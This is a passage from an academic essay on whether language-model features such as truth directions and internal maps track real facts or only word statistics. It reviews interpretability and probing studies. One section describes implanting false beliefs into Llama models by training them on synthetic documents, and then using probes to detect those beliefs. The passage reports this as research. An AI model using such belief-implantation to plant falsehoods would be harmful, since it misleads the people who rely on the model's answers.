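and add up the results over the whole run. A positive total means that this part of the signal helped to build the feature.

Rofin and colleagues applied the method to a network like the one Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, trained on lists of Othello moves. At any point in a game, the contents of only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the contribution of each part.

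| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part made no detectable contribution. The network still represented them, though less accurately, because of the other two parts, of which the shared part was larger. The shared part produces a by-product in Sober's sense, since the network can represent a square at a point where doing so is useless, because the same weights are useful elsewhere. A network could represent the location of an obscure village for the same reason if it learned its general feature for location from better-known places.

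Myopic training raised the loss much more in small models trained on children's stories than in GPT-2, with a loss of 3.29 against 2.53 for ordinary training. Yet probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. In contrast, the pre-cached part of the signal contributed substantially to a feature for how far into the story a passage came. A large effect on the loss therefore does not show which features depended on the blocked route, so each feature needs to be measured separately.

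Neither study examined a location feature. But a gradient is a sum over predictions, so the same calculation could divide it between factual and formulaic passages instead of between next and later tokens. This would measure how much each kind of passage contributed to the location feature in the original run, without training a new network whose features might differ for other reasons. However, it would require repeating the whole run, which Rofin and colleagues consider impractical for large models.

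### When separating true from false lowers the loss

Probes can separate true statements from false ones in many language models. A feature for whether statements are true seems to be a clear case of tracking the world, since nothing in the wording of "The capital of France is Rome" marks it as false. But pretraining does not reward truth, so something else must explain why such a feature would develop.

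Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation based on how true and false statements are distributed. They consider passages that contain two statements, each made up of a subject ("the capital of France") and an attribute ("Paris"). The argument has four steps:

1. The network memorises the attribute that usually follows each subject.
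2. When it has to predict the second attribute, it does well to expect the usual one if the second statement is true. If the statement is false, any of hundreds of other attributes may come next, and confidence in the usual one is costly.
3. The network therefore predicts better if it can tell how likely the second statement is to be true.
4. The first statement is evidence about this only if true statements tend to occur with true ones and false statements with false ones.

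Suppose that half of all statements are true and that the two statements in a passage are both true or both false with probability c. If there are very many possible attributes, recognising whether the first statement is true saves

1 + c log₂ c + (1 − c) log₂(1 − c)

bits on the second attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues derive the saving for passages whose statements always match, with a proportion ρ of true passages. It is then −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

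| Share of true statements | How often the two match in truth | Saving in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always | 1 |
| 50% | 74% of the time | 0.173 |
| 50% | Half the time, as if by chance | 0 |
| 99% | Always | 0.081 |
| 100% | Always | 0 |

The second row has the same saving as the weather example because the calculation is the same, with truth in place of wet and dry words. In the third row, the statements are true as often as in the first, and a feature for truth would be just as accurate, but it would save nothing.

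Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial passages in which 99% of the statements were true. The networks memorised the usual attributes within 1,000 batches. Their activity began to separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time they assigned less probability to the usual attribute after a false statement. The separation developed later when 99.9% of the statements were true, and did not develop when all of them were.

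The one exception was an even simpler network, which had to give equal attention to every earlier token. It developed the separation between true and false statements even when all the training statements were true and the separation could not lower the loss. The separation was a by-product of the way the network compared each attribute with the one it had memorised, so there was selection of a truth feature without selection for it. When training could also adjust the network's attention, the network learned to ignore the first statement and could no longer separate true from false.

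The argument needs falsehoods to occur together in ordinary text. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would also count as false. A test on Llama 3 8B gives better evidence. The correct attribute in a statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, as expected if the model had learned that falsehoods occur together.

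The artificial passages don't describe a real world, so "true" means only that an attribute is the one usually paired with its subject. If most documents named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same process would produce a feature that grouped "Canberra" with the falsehoods. The experiment therefore explains how a truth feature can develop under H2. H1 would also require an explanation of why the usual attribute is usually correct.

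### Groups of speakers

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that reliable sources resemble one another, for instance in style, and that a model learns to recognise them as a group. They tested this with equations written by four imaginary speakers. Each arithmetical symbol had two possible meanings, and the researchers chose at random which one counted as true.

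In one set of training data, two speakers used the true meaning of every symbol at least 80% of the time, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In the other set, each speaker was reliable about different symbols, so there was no generally reliable group. Joshi and colleagues fitted probes on half of the symbols to predict whether the network's answer would be true, then tested them on the rest. The probes did better, and their results varied less, when the training data had a reliable group.

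In a further experiment, a new speaker used three symbols with their true meanings, and the network had to continue for that speaker with a fourth. When the training data included a reliable group, the network gave the true answer. Without one, it tended to give the false answer, because the most similar speaker in the training data had been wrong about the fourth symbol. Both data sets contained true equations for every symbol, but they differed in whether being right about one symbol went with being right about another.

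Chance decided which meanings were true, so nothing about the true meanings themselves could have favoured them. Joshi and colleagues could have swapped the labels "true" and "false" without changing any equation, and the networks would have learned the same two groups. The researchers also leave open whether the feature that real models use represents truth or merely something superficial that truthful sources share.

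Their experiment on Alpaca, a chatbot based on Meta's first Llama model, suggests that the grouping is at least useful. Human raters judged 32% of Alpaca's answers to a set of questions truthful before training. After Alpaca was trained on true answers to other questions, which had no facts in common with the first set, the figure rose to 58%. Training on false answers instead reduced the figure to 7%.

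### Errors that agree with one another

The common-cause argument suggests why truth might have an advantage in real text. Independent authors who get a fact right agree with one another, while those who get it wrong may be wrong in different ways. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how training handles inconsistent and consistent errors. He trained networks on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

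He measured the probability that a network gave to the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one that his generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)].

A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The networks with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the consistent false rules. The second score was below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a larger set of problems, scored about 55 to 57% against random errors and about 50% against consistent ones.

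When the errors were consistent, the networks usually preferred the more frequent solution, even if it was false. With four false solutions for every correct one, they preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. Krestnikov also replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Networks trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original paragraph slightly less than half the time.

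This fits the earlier calculation about authors, where the consistent error corresponds to a mistake that everyone copies from one source. The result is also consistent with H2, since the networks favoured whatever they could predict from the text. Krestnikov chose how the errors arose, so his experiments cannot show how often errors about real cities are independent. The preference for correct solutions is also fragile. It did not appear in smaller networks on his main set of problems, and for reasons he could not identify, networks did favour the truth over one false rule of a different type, with a score of 55.6% for the correct solutions.

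### Training on documents that describe false facts

Of the four designs from the previous section, researchers have most thoroughly carried out the one that changes the text while the world stays the same. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) worked with Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been pretrained and post-trained. For each of 24 falsehoods, they separately trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents that treated the falsehood as fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Some falsehoods were plausible, such as a golfer having turned down a contract, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

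A model trained on documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature even when it wrote software for an oven. Models also continued to state most of the falsehoods when told that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles.

Slocum and colleagues fitted a probe to the model's internal activity on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, then applied it to the new material. For all but the most absurd claims, the probe mostly classified the falsehood as true and the actual fact as false. The probe's direction still separated true from false in general knowledge, but training had moved particular claims from one side to the other.

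They then made the test harder by implanting 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted probes specifically to tell truths from implanted falsehoods and tried each probe on a claim it had not been fitted on. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five conceivable but false claims about earlier events.

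Slocum and colleagues are cautious about taking the exposed falsehoods as a sign that the model still tracked the facts. Their analysis of one successful probe found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text is. The artificial documents did contain more words that express surprise, so the probe may have detected an unusual style. The model had also already been trained on a great deal of text about gravity, which the new documents contradicted, so its resistance to the absurd claims could come from the older text.

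H1 and H2 both predict that a feature will follow altered documents, so the result favours neither. The experiment shows how easily a feature that usually varies with the facts can follow text that departs from them. It does not explain why pretraining kept the feature, because training on the altered documents began only after the feature had developed.

### Deriving the map from word statistics

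Gurnee and Tegmark presented the map they found in Llama-2 as evidence against the view that such models learn only superficial statistics, but later work has derived maps of this kind from the statistics themselves. The proof by Karkada and colleagues starts from the quantity

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½ [P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)],

which is positive if words i and j occur near each other more often than chance would predict. Word vectors store the strongest patterns in this table. If M depends only on the interval between two months, those patterns are waves around the year. The strongest wave completes one cycle a year, and a vector needs two numbers, a sine and a cosine, to record a month's place in it. Plotting the two numbers against each other gives a circle.

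The faster waves are weaker. If M falls off exponentially with the interval, over a range σ, then for many evenly spaced words the variance that belongs to the wave with n cycles is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²).

When σ = 1 and the year has length 2, the wave with one cycle has about 3.7 times the variance of the wave with two, so the vectors form a circle with smaller ripples. Years of history lie on a line instead of a circle, so the slowest wave rises from one end to the other, and a linear probe can read the approximate date from it. Each faster wave makes the reading more precise. The same applies in two dimensions to places on a map.

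Other studies extend the derivation to different shapes. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) replaces distance on a map with distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. Words that are close in the tree occur together more often, and vectors with more dimensions capture finer branches. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) covers any set of words whose statistics stay the same under a group of symmetries, such as the rotations of a sphere. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that such accounts explain a fixed arrangement of words and usually rely on simplified models. It also finds that the average pattern of attention in transformers correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may be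 why the simplified accounts work as well as they do.

These derivations show that token statistics are enough to produce a map, which removes one argument for H1. They don't establish H2, because they assume that co-occurrence depends on distance and don't explain why it does. Real cities that are close together co-occur more often because people travel, trade and write more between them. But novels set on an invented continent could have the same statistics if their characters mostly travelled to neighbouring towns, and the derivation would then produce a map of a place that does not exist. The derivation is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether real distances help explain why training retained the feature.

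### Moving the map inside a finished network

Williams proposes a test that needs only a finished network, which avoids the compute required for retraining. The test changes the network's internal activity in two ways, once to match the real map more closely and once to match the word statistics more closely, and compares how much each change improves the network's performance. This requires cases where the map and the word statistics disagree. For example, Sydney and Lagos may occur with the names of their countries more often than the capitals, Canberra and Abuja, do.

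Williams adds that the measure of performance must suit the model's training. If the model has had only pretraining, the measure should be the probability it assigns to the tokens people write, and if it has also learned from human feedback, the accuracy of its answers. The same change could therefore count as an improvement in one model but not the other.

Suppose a feature represents how far north a town lies on a scale from 0 to 100. The town's true position is 60, the words that occur with its name suit a town at 50, and the feature's value is 55. If later layers turn this value directly into predictions about words, changing it to 50 should improve those predictions and changing it to 60 should worsen them. But if later layers are set up to receive the true position and subtract 10 to allow for people's mistakes, 60 is the better value. The test therefore shows which value the later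 layers are set up to use.

Chen, Gan and colleagues carried out part of such a test in 2023, in an experiment that Williams describes. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activity for a city towards or away from the value the probe associated with the city's true coordinates. Pushing it away made the models considerably worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

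This is good evidence that the models use the activity the probes read. But as Williams points out, Chen, Gan and colleagues tested only the match with the real map. Activity that moves away from a city's true coordinates usually also moves away from whatever fits the words around its name, so either match could explain the damage. The researchers also scored the answers for truth. Neither model had learned from human feedback, so by Williams's standard they should have measured the probability the models gave to the words people write.

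### Present use and past retention

Even the complete test would show only how a network uses a feature now, while H1 and H2 concern why training retained it. A feature's current use can differ from the reason it was retained, just as a trait that evolved because of one effect can later become useful for another. For example, a feature that developed because it helped predict weather reports might now mainly affect answers about holidays.

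A feature's present use is still evidence about its past, just as the pumping of living hearts is evidence about why hearts evolved. If the experimenter runs the test on text like the training data, the feature's effects will probably resemble those it had near the end of training. Rofin and colleagues show this more precisely for their own question. When they remove a feature from a finished network, the ratio of the effect on later predictions to the effect on the next one approximates the ratio of the pre-cached signal to the direct signal. They used this approximation on Gemma 2, which was too large for them to retrain, but they stress that it holds only near the final weights. An experimenter could apply Williams's test to copies of a network saved throughout training to see whether the feature's use had changed.

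Even a clear result from Williams's test could be misleading, because the test depends on towns whose locations the documents get wrong. Suppose the documents are right about 990 of 1,000 towns, and that the locations explain why independent authors agree about those 990. Training may then have retained the feature because it tracks location, which would make H1 true. But for the other ten towns, the documents' version predicts the text better than the true locations do, so the test could still favour the word statistics.

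No test on a finished network can distinguish two histories that led to the same weights. For example, the people who wrote the training documents might each have checked where a town was, or they might all have copied one atlas whose maker had guessed the town's position and happened to be right. If the documents were exactly the same in both cases, training could produce the same network. On the common-cause argument, the town's location helps explain why the feature was retained in the first case, while the atlas-maker's guess explains it in the second. Moving the feature towards the real map would have the same effect on the network's predictions in both cases.
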